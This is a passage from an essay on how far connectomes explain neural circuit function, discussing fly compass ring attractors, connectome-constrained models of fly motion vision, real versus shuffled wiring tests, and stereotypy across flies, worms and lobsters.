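The smallest ring that works with these connections has four neurons, and it shows why the strength of the connections matters. The neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. With J_E = 4, J_I = −4 and c = 1, each neuron excites itself just enough to cancel its own leak. When the bump lies between 0° and 90°, only those two neurons are active. Inhibition holds their combined activity at 1 but doesn't affect how they share it. The bump is at 45° if each has 0.5, and at about 6° if the first has 0.9 and the second 0.1. Every split is equally stable, so two neurons can store any angle between their preferred headings.

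A turn shifts activity from the first neuron to the second. The 180° neuron reaches its threshold just as the first stops firing, and the next pair takes over. In larger rings, too, the number of active neurons has to stay constant, with one joining at the front of the bump exactly as another drops out at the back.

If J_E is 5% too strong, each neuron's excitation of itself slightly exceeds its leak, so the difference in activity between the two neurons grows. With the 0.1-second time constant that Noorman and colleagues used, the difference doubles every 1.4 seconds until one neuron has all the activity and the bump is stuck at that neuron's preferred heading. If J_E is 5% too weak, the difference halves every 1.4 seconds and the bump gets stuck midway between the two neurons' preferred headings.

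Their formulas for a ring of eight imply that a walking fly's bump would follow turns of any speed if J_E were exactly 4. If J_E were 1% too high, the bump would stay still during turns slower than about 2° per second. This limit rises to about 18° per second when J_E is 10% too high, and to about 37° per second when J_E is 6, midway between two correct settings. Above the limit the bump moves, but unevenly. When J_E is 6 and the fly turns at 75° per second, the bump's slowest speed is a third of its fastest.

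The tuning error a ring can tolerate around a given setting grows in proportion to its number of neurons. So does its resistance to random noise, which makes the bump wander even when the tuning is perfect. Among the correct settings for a given ring, those with stronger excitation and narrower bumps tolerate more error.

Nobody has shown that the fly's synapses have this precision. Noorman and colleagues present their ring as a demonstration of what a small network can do, not as a detailed description of the fly's circuit. They suggest that properties of the neurons omitted from the equation may explain why the flies' bumps drifted less than the noisy model predicts. This again raises the possibility, proposed in 2015, that mechanisms inside the cells help to store the heading. These mechanisms could work alongside the ring, since the competition between bumps shows that the connections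 matter but not that they alone store the heading.

In *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, Biswas and colleagues asked whether the fly's wiring is compatible with a perfectly smooth ring. They built networks that obey the connectome's constraints, with EPG neurons exciting their neighbours and exchanging signals with inhibitory neurons, and found three kinds of solution that can hold a bump at any heading. Where the connections deviate from a solution, scaling all the synapses of a given cell type by the right factor can compensate. Neuromodulators might do this in a living fly.

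The measured wiring can therefore support an exact ring if the connection strengths are right, but it does not show that the fly has one, or which of the three kinds it would be. All three reproduce the observed activity of the EPG neurons, so more recordings of the bump would not distinguish them. They predict different activity in the inhibitory neurons, which experimenters could record.

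## Whether wiring alone would have revealed the function

Theory came before observation even for the fly's compass, which seems the most likely of the six circuits to reveal its function through its wiring, because its neurons form a physical ring. Theorists trying to explain cells in rats had worked out what such a ring could do twenty years before anyone saw activity travel around one. Most of the other circuits have a similar history.

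| Circuit | Computation proposed | Evidence for the proposal | Cells found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barn owl sound localization | 1948 | Theory, with human hearing in mind | 1990: delay lines and coincidence detectors |
| Fly motion detection | 1956 | A beetle's turning | 2013: direction selectivity in T4 and T5 |
| Retinal direction selectivity | 1965 | Spikes from rabbit ganglion cells | 2002: selective starburst dendrites |
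| Electric fish jamming avoidance | By 1980 | Mostly the fish's responses to artificial waves | 1986: circuit that compares timing |
| Locust looming detection | 1995 | Firing of the LGMD | Before 1995: the LGMD itself |
| Fly heading | 1995 | Head-direction cells in rats | 2015: moving bump in the EPG neurons |

### The order of discovery

These dates support an argument that researchers completed most of the six explanations from parts they already had. In every circuit except the locust's, researchers described the computation before they knew which cells perform it. The description came from behaviour, recordings or theory, never from a wiring diagram. They then used it to decide which cells to look for and what to measure in them.

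The dates are the strongest part of the argument. The gap between proposing the theory and finding the cells was 42 years for the owl and 57 years for the fly's motion detectors. The retina is a partial exception, since Barlow and Levick were recording from the direction-selective output cells when they proposed the veto. But they did not know which cells supplied it, and their guess was wrong.

It is harder to establish how heavily later researchers relied on the theory, because they rarely report what they would have done without it. The clearest case is the fly's LPi neurons, which researchers predicted from the need for subtraction before finding them. In the electric fish, physiologists likewise knew from behavioural experiments what kind of neuron to look for.

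The locust differs from the other cases because researchers knew about the LGMD neuron before they had a formula for its response, and they derived the formula from the cell's own firing. But the wiring did not reveal the function here either. Researchers tested the cell with expanding squares because they already knew that it responds to approaching objects, and nobody estimated the number of its synapses until two decades later.

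How people found these explanations is a separate question from how they could have found them. Nobody could have mapped a fly's visual system in 1956, so the theory had to come first. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) makes the same historical observation about several fly circuits and takes it as a reason to attempt the harder task of predicting what cells do before anyone has recorded from them.

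### How wiring changed the theories

Besides filling gaps in existing theories, wiring diagrams have also given researchers new hypotheses to test. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern, Loesche and colleagues, 2025) cites the fly's motion pathway as an example. After years of work on behaviour and physiology, maps of the inputs to T4 and T5 cells suggested new mechanisms, and experimenters spent the next decade testing them.

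The resulting detector had three arms, a design that neither Hassenstein and Reichardt nor Barlow and Levick had proposed. In the retina, Briggman and colleagues' map ruled out several models that recordings had not.

These are large changes to the algorithm, but biologists thought that T4 helps to detect motion both before and after they had the map. Nern and colleagues remark that there is little mystery about what visual areas are for, and that this knowledge guides the analysis of the neurons in them. A map that corrects an algorithm is very useful, but its readers still need some idea of what the algorithm is supposed to achieve.

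### Training a network on the fly's wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tested how much wiring can reveal about function. They built a connectome-constrained model, a simulated network whose connections come from a connectome while other parameters remain adjustable. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types, spread over 721 columns, and about 1.5 million connections.

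Since a connectome does not give the strength of synapses, Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all synapses from a given cell type onto another have the same strength. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell are therefore exactly twice as strong as five, but training has to determine how the strength of an Mi1 synapse compares with that of a Tm3 synapse. Cells of the same type also share a resting voltage and a time constant. This leaves 734 free parameters, whereas a network without the connectome would need well over a million.

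To set those parameters, the researchers trained the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image is moving. The training images came from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film. A small additional network, the decoder, estimated the motion from the simulated activity at a single instant. Because the decoder could not compare earlier and later images itself, the simulated fly neurons had to make that comparison. Training used no recordings from real neurons.

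The researchers trained 50 such models from different starting points and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, those ten correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to brightening or darkening for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from physiology. They also predicted that T4 detects moving bright edges, that T5 detects moving dark edges, and that the cells providing their input have no preferred direction.

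The models did much worse without training. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the full connectome but chose the 734 parameters at random, the models still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but did not predict which cells are direction-selective or which directions those cells prefer. Trained models that contained only the connections between cell types, and not those between individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly.

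Knowledge of the circuit's function enters the model through training, because training reduces an error and somebody has to decide what counts as an error. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion because decades of research had linked this circuit to it. That research also gave them recordings to check the model against. Someone who did not know what the circuit was for would have had no reason to prefer optic flow to recognising shapes, and a different task might have led to different parameters. The researchers say that neither the wiring nor the task alone can determine the mechanism. They started with the circuit's wiring and overall function and worked out the roles of many individual cells, which is an impressive completion of a partial explanation.

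The model is also better at predicting what cells respond to than how they do it. Groschner and colleagues found that lifting inhibition in a real T4 cell multiplies the effect of excitation on its voltage. This cannot happen in the model, where inputs only add to or subtract from a neuron's voltage. Simulated T4 cells detect direction mainly because inhibition from Mi4 arrives early for motion one way, suppressing the response, and late for motion the other way. The model alone would therefore not have revealed how real T4 cells multiply signals.

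Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their approach worked partly because the fly's neurons are sparsely connected, which leaves fewer ways to perform a task. They tested this using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits as stand-ins for unknown brains. For each network, they copied which units connect but not how strongly, then trained the copy on the same task. The activity of the copy's units correlated with that of the originals at 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but at only 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density, so such estimates would matter much more in a densely wired circuit than in a sparse one.

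### A prediction without a training task

Seung's prediction, which requires no model training, concerns Dm3, a group of three cell types in the fly's medulla. Anatomists first described such cells in 1970, but by 2024 nobody had reported recording their responses to visual stimuli.

Dm3 cells receive their strongest input from Tm1 cells. Each column has one Tm1 cell, which responds to a spot about one facet wide. Seung mapped which Tm1 cells contact a given Dm3 cell, and through how many synapses, to predict the patch of the scene that should excite it. These patches were about four times as long as they were wide, and each of the three Dm3 types had patches along a different main axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. He concluded that Dm3 cells respond best to edges or bars at a particular angle, as many cells in the visual cortex of mammals do, and made the same prediction for the three types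 of TmY cells that Dm3 cells contact.

The connections among these six types fit the idea. Dm3 cells mostly inhibit cells that should prefer other angles, which would sharpen each cell's preference. TmY cells mostly excite TmY cells of their own type, which could help the fly perceive a broken contour as continuous. Theorists had proposed both arrangements for the mammalian cortex more than 40 years earlier. Physiologists had also already found that LC15 cells, which carry signals towards the central brain, respond to bars at any angle. The wiring accounts for this, because LC15 cells receive input from all three TmY types.

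Seung's analysis comes much closer to recovering function from wiring than the motion model does, but it still relies on knowledge that the wiring did not supply. Seung already knew that the cells were visual and, from recordings, what Tm1 cells respond to. He also recognised the wiring pattern from theories of the cortex.

In making this prediction, Seung assumed that direct connections from Tm1 determine where a stimulus can excite a TmY cell, and that longer chains of connections only modify the response. If chains of excitatory cells can drive a TmY cell by themselves, it will respond to a longer strip of the scene than he predicts. His suggestion about another cell type, LC10e, is more speculative. LC10e receives input from two TmY types that should prefer different angles. With the same wiring, a high threshold might make LC10e fire only when both types are active, and so detect corners,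 while a low threshold would make it respond to either angle alone.

Recordings could confirm which angles Dm3 and TmY cells respond to most strongly, but showing that the fly uses these cells to recognise shapes would take behavioural experiments.

### One wiring diagram, many solutions

Seung did not turn his diagram into a working simulation, because he thought too many of its parameters were unknown. The review *Connectomes* likewise treats a wiring diagram as necessary but not sufficient for a simulation.

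A single neuron shows how much the unknown parameters can matter. Suppose it excites itself through ten synapses, and each feeds back a fraction s of its activity. Without feedback, its activity would fade with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. With feedback, the time constant is

20 ms / (1 − 10s)

A connectome would show the same ten synapses whatever the value of s, but the neuron's function depends on that value. If s is 0.05, activity fades with a time constant of 40 milliseconds, and the neuron follows its input closely. If s is 0.099, the time constant is 2 seconds, and the neuron works as a short-term memory. If s is more than 0.1, activity grows until something else stops it.

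Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in whole networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). According to Dhawan's summary in *FlyHack* (2026), they found that connectivity often does not determine a network's dynamics, but that recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can resolve the uncertainty.

The T4 subtype T4c prefers upward motion, but only some of the 50 models trained by Lappalainen and colleagues reproduced this preference. In others T4c preferred downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. The average task errors for the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models with the direction reversed did less than half a percent worse than those with the correct direction. The decoder is trained together with the rest of the network, so it can learn to treat a cell's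 activity as a sign of either direction.

The backward models also swapped the properties of Mi4 and Mi9, the slow inhibitory cells on either side of T4's centre. With the two exchanged, a bright edge triggers inhibition from the opposite side, which reverses T4's preferred direction. Combined with the wiring, a recording of T4c's preferred direction would be enough to reject these models and to infer the properties of Mi4 and Mi9 correctly.

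Without such a recording, a researcher might choose the models that perform the task best. Lappalainen and colleagues found that these tended to have more realistic direction selectivity. But Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026) report in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* that this choice is unreliable. They retrained sets of such models under nominally identical conditions and got similar task performance each time. The groups of models with the lowest errors did not reliably match the tuning measured in flies, and small differences in performance changed which group ranked first.

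Dhawan examined the 50 published models individually. Each has eight subtypes of T4 and T5, and only 190 of the resulting 400 preferred directions were within 45° of the fly's. Chance would give about 100, so the models have some predictive value, but an individual model is a poor guide to an individual cell. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, including Lappalainen, edited and combined the weights of two trained models to produce one in which all eight subtypes had accurate direction selectivity (*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, 2026).

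The models also differ in which cells they depend on. Dhawan started with a core of photoreceptors, lamina cells, T4 and T5, and used a search to add other cell types one at a time. The search succeeded if at least six of the eight subtypes kept half of their selectivity and roughly the same preferred direction as in the complete model. It succeeded within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 models. All 25 successful sets included Mi1, but only 17 included Mi4 and only 16 included Mi9, although both are main inputs to T4 in the fly.

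This criterion is lenient in that it compares each model with itself rather than with the fly. It also ignores the size of the responses. When Dhawan required responses of roughly normal size in six of the successful models, only two passed. A failed search does not prove that a model has no small circuit for detecting motion, because adding one type at a time can miss combinations that only work together. Still, the same wiring and the same task can produce networks that a researcher would explain differently.

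A model can also behave like a fly for reasons unrelated to the fly's wiring. Dhawan trained convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, on the same optic-flow task. For one reverse-phi pattern, 13 of 15 convolutional networks signalled the reversed direction, as did 37 of the 50 fly models. Reproducing the illusion is therefore not evidence that a model uses the fly's mechanism. Flies also turn in response to certain stationary patterns of light and dark gradients, and neither kind of network reproduced this response.

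### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

If the fly's wiring suits its function, a network with that wiring should outperform one with shuffled connections. Several groups made this comparison in 2026, and their results depend heavily on how they set the parameters that the connectome does not specify.

The simplest way to compare real and shuffled wiring is to adjust the parameters until the real wiring works, then use the same parameters with the shuffled wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, uses the motion model and a mirrored version of its connectome to show why this is unfair. The mirrored version reverses every offset, so a connection from a cell two columns to the left comes instead from one two columns to the right. The resulting network responds as the original would to an upside-down scene. With a decoder that allows for this, its error is only about 0.07 higher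 than the original's 5.25, while a network that always outputs no motion has an error of 5.77.

When Liu kept the parameters and decoder from the real wiring, the mirrored network's error rose to 7.01. The error was 5.74 for a network with the synapse counts scrambled across offsets, which destroys the spatial pattern of the inputs. The mirrored wiring did worse than the scrambled wiring in all 50 models, although it can do the task almost perfectly. The method therefore measures how well the parameters suit a wiring diagram rather than how well the diagram suits the task.

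After 20,000 more training steps, the mirrored network still ranked below the scrambled one in all five models that Liu retrained. A fair test would train every version from scratch until it stopped improving. Liu did not do this for the shuffled versions, and an attempt to train the real wiring from scratch did worse than most of the published models. The study is good evidence against this method of comparison, but it does not settle whether the real wiring is better for detecting motion.

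Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, did start both versions from the same random parameters, and the real wiring's early advantage in learning to detect a moving edge's direction disappeared. The real wiring also had no advantage over shuffled wiring that kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. But Dhiman stopped training after 5 or 10 steps, whereas the published models had about 250,000. After five steps, both versions had errors of about 0.52. If the error is averaged over the direction's two coordinates, as is usual, always answering zero would score 0.5, so neither network had learned anything yet. The shuffling was also mild, with about 0.17 swaps per connection. Each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the wiring stayed the same.

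Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, trained each wiring separately, which avoids the bias that Liu describes. They used a connectome of the whole adult brain and tested it on colours, shapes and numbers of dots. All versions were nearly perfect on colour. On shapes and numbers, the real wiring did slightly better than shuffled versions with connections of similar length, but worse than wiring shuffled without regard to distance, which reached 70% accuracy on shapes compared with 64% for the real wiring.

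They conclude, plausibly, that the fly's wiring is efficient for its length. But they measured length as the distance between cell bodies, and an insect's cell bodies generally lie outside the regions where its neurons connect. They also gave signals only three steps to spread, which probably favours long connections. Even if the conclusion is right, it is about the wiring's efficiency rather than its function. The network can learn three different tasks with the same wiring, and this gives little indication of which task the wiring is for.

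In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated a fly that reached an average of 29.2 of 32 surrounding sources with its real wiring, but only 3.5 with rewired connections. According to Liu, however, both versions used the same published parameters. In a smaller test with three sources, the rewired fly reached an average of 0.15, but 2.55 when the researchers held constant a single internal signal representing valence. Much of the rewired network could evidently still steer the fly.

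Liu also shows that tuning each wiring separately can give the wrong answer if the best parameters are unrealistic. In a model of the mushroom body, a centre for learning smells, Liu compared the real wiring from one group of cells to their targets with a shuffled version. After separate tuning, accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real wiring, but it was 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only parameters consistent with physiological data. At the values that imaging studies imply, the model with the real wiring barely learned, which must be a failure of the model because flies do learn smells.

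The advantage of the real wiring held up best in the compass. Liu simulated 155 of its neurons with 400 combinations of unmeasured parameters, such as the strength of excitation and inhibition. The real wiring held a bump of activity with 42% of these combinations. Shuffling the connections of the PEN neurons reduced this to 10%, shuffling the outputs of the Delta7 neurons to 5%, and rewiring the whole circuit to zero. The real wiring also performed better when Liu tuned each version separately.

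So this wiring makes a bump likely under a wide range of conditions. No one has shown as much for the motion circuit. But Liu was looking for a bump and scored the networks on how well they stored a heading. Yad and Nabila studied nine versions of the wiring from four flies in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026). They found that with more freedom to adjust individual neurons, even shuffled compass wiring can store a heading, though not as a position on a ring.

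## Neurons that can be found again in every animal

Comparing the fly's real wiring with a shuffled version assumes that all flies have the same wiring. Most of the evidence in the six cases depends on a similar assumption. The account of the T4 cell, for example, combines the wiring of a few dead flies with voltages from living ones and the behaviour of others. Nobody has mapped, recorded from and silenced the same T4 cell, so this evidence can be combined only if T4 cells do the same job in different flies.

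### Individuals, types and connections

Stereotypy, the degree to which cells and connections recur from one animal to the next, can apply to individual neurons, cell types or connections. The locust's LGMD is a single identified neuron, while the fly's T4 and T5 are cell types that repeat across the eye. Drummond, Zhao and Borst (2026), in *Population morphology implies a common developmental blueprint for Drosophila motion detectors*, report about 6,000 of these cells in each optic lobe, and no T4 cell has a shape distinctive enough to identify it in a second fly. Seung notes that most types in the fly's central brain consist of one neuron and its mirror twin on the other side, while most types in the optic lobe contain many cells.

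Connections can vary even when a neuron's type is easy to recognise. Kenyon cells, the small and numerous neurons of the fly's mushroom body, receive largely random inputs from the smell pathway. Their number also varies from fly to fly. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 2,600 on each side of one fly's brain and 1,917 on the mapped side of another's.

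Schlegel and colleagues also proposed defining a cell type as a group of cells that resemble cells in another brain more closely than they resemble any other cells in their own. Because this definition requires types to recur across brains, their recurrence is not a discovery, but the number of neurons that fit into such types is still informative.

### What researchers can do with them

An identified neuron lets laboratories pool their results. Gabbiani's and Rind's groups disagreed for two decades about how the LGMD works, but they knew they were studying the same neuron.

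A cell type that repeats within an animal can provide thousands of samples from that animal. Drummond and colleagues measured the dendrites of every T4 and T5 cell in one fly, about 11,000 cells. The cells differed in orientation and slightly in how far they spread, but their branching showed no consistent difference between T4 and T5 or among the subtypes. One model neuron can therefore reasonably represent the shape of thousands of these cells.

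Cells of the same type also tend to switch on the same genes, so researchers can breed flies in which only those cells make a light-sensitive protein or a toxin. Nern and colleagues released a large collection of such fly lines along with their catalogue of the optic lobe, which sorts about 53,000 neurons into 732 types. Anyone with the right line can repeat an intervention on the same cell type.

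Özmen, Drummond and colleagues (2026), in *Homotypic dendritic interactions constrain growth and receptor distribution in Drosophila T4 neurons*, used this kind of access to test whether T4 cells need their neighbours. They gave T4 cells a gene that triggers cell death. A heat shock during development reversed the gene in a few random cells of the roughly 3,000 in each lobe, and only those cells survived and glowed. The survivors had larger dendrites than normal, with more glutamate receptors spread over a wider area, but on average the dendrites kept their usual orientation and the cells still preferred the usual direction of motion. Neighbours therefore limit the size of a T4 cell's dendrites but don't give the cell its direction selectivity. Different cells survive in each fly, so this conclusion depends on T4 cells of the same subtype being interchangeable.

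Stereotyped connections let researchers use one animal's wiring to interpret another's activity. Nearly all fly research that relies on a connectome does this.

### Is stereotypy a precondition?

These advantages suggest an argument that nobody could explain a circuit without stereotypy:

1. An explanation needs wiring, recordings and interventions, and one animal can rarely supply them all.
2. Researchers can combine evidence from several animals only if they can tell which parts correspond.
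3. The combined evidence is a good guide only if corresponding parts work in the same way.

The claim about single animals is mostly right. Briggman and colleagues recorded from a mouse retina and then mapped the same tissue, but they relied on other animals for evidence that starburst cells inhibit ganglion cells.

Researchers also need to match parts between animals, but those parts can be cell types instead of individual neurons. The mouse retina has more than 40 types of ganglion cell, Nern and colleagues note, and the cells of each type form a mosaic that covers the retina. Nobody can find a particular ganglion cell again in a second mouse. Briggman and colleagues still found their rule about starburst dendrites, and other researchers can check it on any ganglion cell of the right type.

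Similarly, the electric fish's spherical cells, giant cells and small cells are types with typical connections, and identifying them was enough to locate where the fish compares timing. The explanation is weaker at the next step, where amplitude signals are gated and researchers recognise the cells only by their responses. This hints that explanations are weaker when cell types are less clear, though it is only one case.

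So identified neurons help but aren't necessary. Some recurring structure probably is necessary, and neuron types that connect by consistent rules seem to be enough. The remaining assumption, that corresponding parts work the same way, is the most doubtful of the three.

### Similar rhythms from different settings

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers can identify the same neurons in each animal, and they mapped the main connections decades ago. If identifying the neurons and mapping their connections were enough to explain a circuit, this one should be easy to explain.

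One of its outputs, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters. A pacemaker group of one AB and two PD neurons fires a burst of spikes that inhibits the other neurons. When the burst ends, they rebound from the inhibition and fire, first the single LP neuron and then the five to eight PY neurons. The pacemaker group then fires again.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the circuit's properties have to be set to produce this rhythm. They reduced it to three model neurons, one for each group, linked by seven inhibitory synapses. Four synapses could have any of five strengths and three could have any of six. The weakest setting was zero, and the strongest all but fixed the receiving cell's voltage. There were also five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different mixtures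 of ion channels. The number of possible circuits was

5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000

and they simulated every one. About 20% produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A simulated rhythm had to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on each of 15 measures, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%.

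These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always very weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues then chose three reference circuits and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 measures. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and even among these, most of the synapses varied over their full range.

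The settings still matter, since almost 98% of them failed the stricter test, but they matter in combination. This creates a problem for pooling data, even from identified neurons. Suppose a rhythm requires the product of two synaptic strengths to lie between 80 and 120. One lobster has strengths of 5 and 20, another has 20 and 5, and both produce the rhythm. Averaging them gives 12.5 and 12.5, with a product of about 156, so the averaged circuit would not produce it. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues reported a failure of this kind in 2002, in a model of a single neuron.

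The simulation shows how much circuits could vary, but real circuits may vary less. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether large databases of models are a suitable way to settle how real circuits are built. Real circuits also have to keep working when neuromodulators alter their cells, and Prinz and colleagues accepted that this might rule out many of their solutions. However, experimenters have measured severalfold differences between animals in the ion currents of the same identified neuron. Later models also point towards wide variation. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted range across one set of simulated circuits that all fired in the same order.

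Despite degeneracy, the sequence of burst, inhibition and rebound describes all the working circuits, and each step belongs to particular cells. It is harder to predict the effect of weakening one synapse in one lobster, because the effect can depend on that lobster's other circuit properties, and a connectome would supply only some of them. According to *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), the pyloric rhythm is less tolerant of changes in its neurons' ion channels, which a connectome does not show, than of changes in its synapses.

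### A whole animal of identified neurons

In the worm *C. elegans*, the entire nervous system is stereotyped. Biologists have named all 302 neurons and can kill the same cell in one worm after another, as they did in the tail-touch experiments.

Forty years after the first wiring diagram, researchers can explain some behaviours well but have no general way to predict the worm's behaviour from its wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time while imaging the others, and found that signals often spread differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their synapses. The wiring also varies between worms. In 2021 Daniel Witvliet and colleagues compared eight genetically identical worms of various ages and found enough differences in their connections to make each brain partly unique.

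In the worm, as in the lobster, stereotypy makes experiments repeatable but is not sufficient for an explanation.

### How alike two flies are

Researchers can now measure stereotypy directly in the fly, because they have mapped several brains. Schlegel and colleagues compared both sides of one female's brain with the mapped half of another's. They counted all the synapses from one cell type to another as a single connection.

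Only 53% of the connections in the second fly also appeared in the first. The two sides of the first fly's brain shared only about 60%, so most of the mismatch between the flies does not come from differences between individuals. Much of it comes from weak connections. A connection of more than ten synapses had a better than 90% chance of being found again. Such connections are 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses.

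The strength of a connection is less predictable than its existence. Connections with 30 synapses in one fly had 29 on average in the other, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13. Some of this variation comes from the mapping, since software misses some synapses and detects others that don't exist. Schlegel and colleagues simulated these errors and found they could account for about 65% of the variation in strength between the two sides of one brain. They advise against interpreting differences of 30% or less.

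They could not find 32% of the second fly's proposed cell types in the first. The most likely reason is that researchers had defined those types from half of one brain and drew distinctions that do not appear in other flies. The definitions have since improved. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. They matched 97.5% of its neurons to types in earlier maps, and had to revise the types of only about 4% of the first female's neurons.

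Wiring is even consistent enough to identify cells without looking at their shapes. In *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment*, Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues (2026) assigned types to about 13,000 neurons in a female fly's nerve cord by matching their connections to those in two males.

Berg and colleagues describe an exception, a visual neuron that appears once on each side of the female's brain but on only one side of the male's, probably because of an error in development. If they had mapped only the side of the male's brain without it, they might have mistaken its absence for a difference between the sexes.

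Their wider comparison shows how easily such mistakes arise. They tested connections between types that look the same in males and females, and 11% of those connections seemed to differ between the sexes. When they reviewed the 500 types involved most often, they reclassified fewer than five. Most of the apparent differences came from errors in tracing neurons or from inconsistent definitions of types. They therefore recommend comparing maps type by type, and doubt that anyone can identify biological differences from two raw wiring diagrams.

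### Nine maps of one compass

*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, October 2026) measured this problem in a single circuit. It used nine versions of the compass: one from each of four flies, and five alternative reconstructions from those same flies. Each alternative differs in one step, which is either how the researchers filtered out weak connections, how far people had corrected the tracing, or which software detected the synapses.

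To compare two versions, Yad and Nabila grouped the connections in each pathway between cell types by the angle they span around the ring, in steps of 45°. They then calculated each angle's share of the pathway's connections, weighted by number of synapses. The distance between the versions is the share that would have to move to turn one into the other, averaged over the pathways. It is zero if the patterns are identical and one if they do not overlap.

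| What differs | Distance |
|---|---|
| Filtering, same fly | 0.022 and 0.038 |
| Corrections to the tracing, same fly | 0.000 and 0.104 |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 0.084 and 0.090 |
| The fly | 0.108 to 0.212 |

Changing the synapse detector therefore changed the measured wiring 78% to 83% as much as switching between the two most similar flies. On three other measures of distance, the range was 56% to 115%. The detector comparison used one fly and an older detector, so newer software might agree better. But the distances between flies also include differences in how separate groups made the maps, so the true biological differences could be smaller than those in the table.

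Yad and Nabila then trained simulated networks on each fly's wiring to remember a heading. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors of 0.3° to 1.6°, compared with 90° for guessing. When they made every connection in some of these networks 1% stronger or weaker, the error rose to between 10° and 28°. Training had balanced excitation against decay almost exactly, as ring attractors require.

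Moving a trained network's settings onto another fly's wiring gave a typical error of 82° to 92°, no better than guessing. Networks trained on the male's wiring also failed on a version of the same male's wiring that kept more of the weak connections, with errors of 13° to 74°, although the two versions were only 0.022 apart. The failure between flies therefore does not show that their compasses are incompatible.

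Training with random disturbances made the networks sturdier but less accurate. At a moderate level of disturbance, their error on their own wiring rose from 0.6° to about 12°, while their error after a 5% change in all connections fell from 67° to 25°. Yad and Nabila also moved these networks to new wiring and then adjusted about 30 numbers, one for each cell type. With different filtering, this cut the error from 45° to 8°. It helped much less with a different synapse detector (83° to 61°) or a different fly (88° to 57°).

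These results are a strong warning that a model network that performs well on one connectome may depend on details of that reconstruction. Modellers should therefore test it on a second reconstruction, preferably of the same animal. The results are much weaker evidence about living flies. Nobody has changed all of a fly's compass synapses by 1%, but it would be surprising if they never varied by that much, and flies still keep a working compass. Either the real circuit does not rely on such an exact balance, or something in the fly keeps restoring it.

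Recordings from 15 flies do not distinguish between these possibilities. Over 40 seconds, the mean squared change in the angle between the bump and the fly's heading was about eight times larger in darkness than with a bright landmark. This is consistent with a gradually drifting memory that vision corrects. However, the trained networks contain no random noise, so Yad and Nabila could not compare the two kinds of drift.

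Biswas and colleagues proposed a rescaling of cell types that works for all four flies' wiring. Flies may therefore resemble the simulated lobster circuits, with the same cells and function but different settings in each animal. To find out, researchers would need to record the compass in a living fly and then map that fly's wiring.

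## Narrow tasks and stimuli under the experimenter's control

The worm and the lobster show that recurring neurons are not enough to explain a circuit. It also helped that researchers could study each of the six circuits with a simple question and a small set of stimuli.

A narrow task requires an animal to estimate one variable, such as the direction an image is moving, and to use that estimate in one way that researchers can measure. The stimuli in a controlled stimulus space differ along only a few dimensions, such as speed and contrast, so researchers can test many values of each.

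| Circuit | Variable | What researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly motion detection | Direction of image motion | Width, speed and contrast of stripes | Turning |
| Retinal direction selectivity | Direction of motion at one place | Direction, speed and position of spots and slits | Spikes of ganglion cells |
| Barn owl sound localization | Difference in arrival time | Time difference, loudness difference, frequency | Turns towards the sound, activity of midbrain neurons |
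| Electric fish jamming avoidance | Whether the neighbour's frequency is higher or lower | Frequency, strength and location of artificial waves | Frequency of the pacemaker |
| Locust looming detection | Approach of an object | Ratio of half-size to speed, contrast | Spikes of the LGMD |
| Fly heading | Heading | Position of a stripe, or darkness | Position of the bump |

The last column fits the definition least well. For the retina, the locust and the fly's compass, researchers relied mainly on neural activity rather than behaviour. This works if the neuron's activity encodes the answer to the task, but they then need separate evidence that the animal uses that answer.

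### Why few dimensions help

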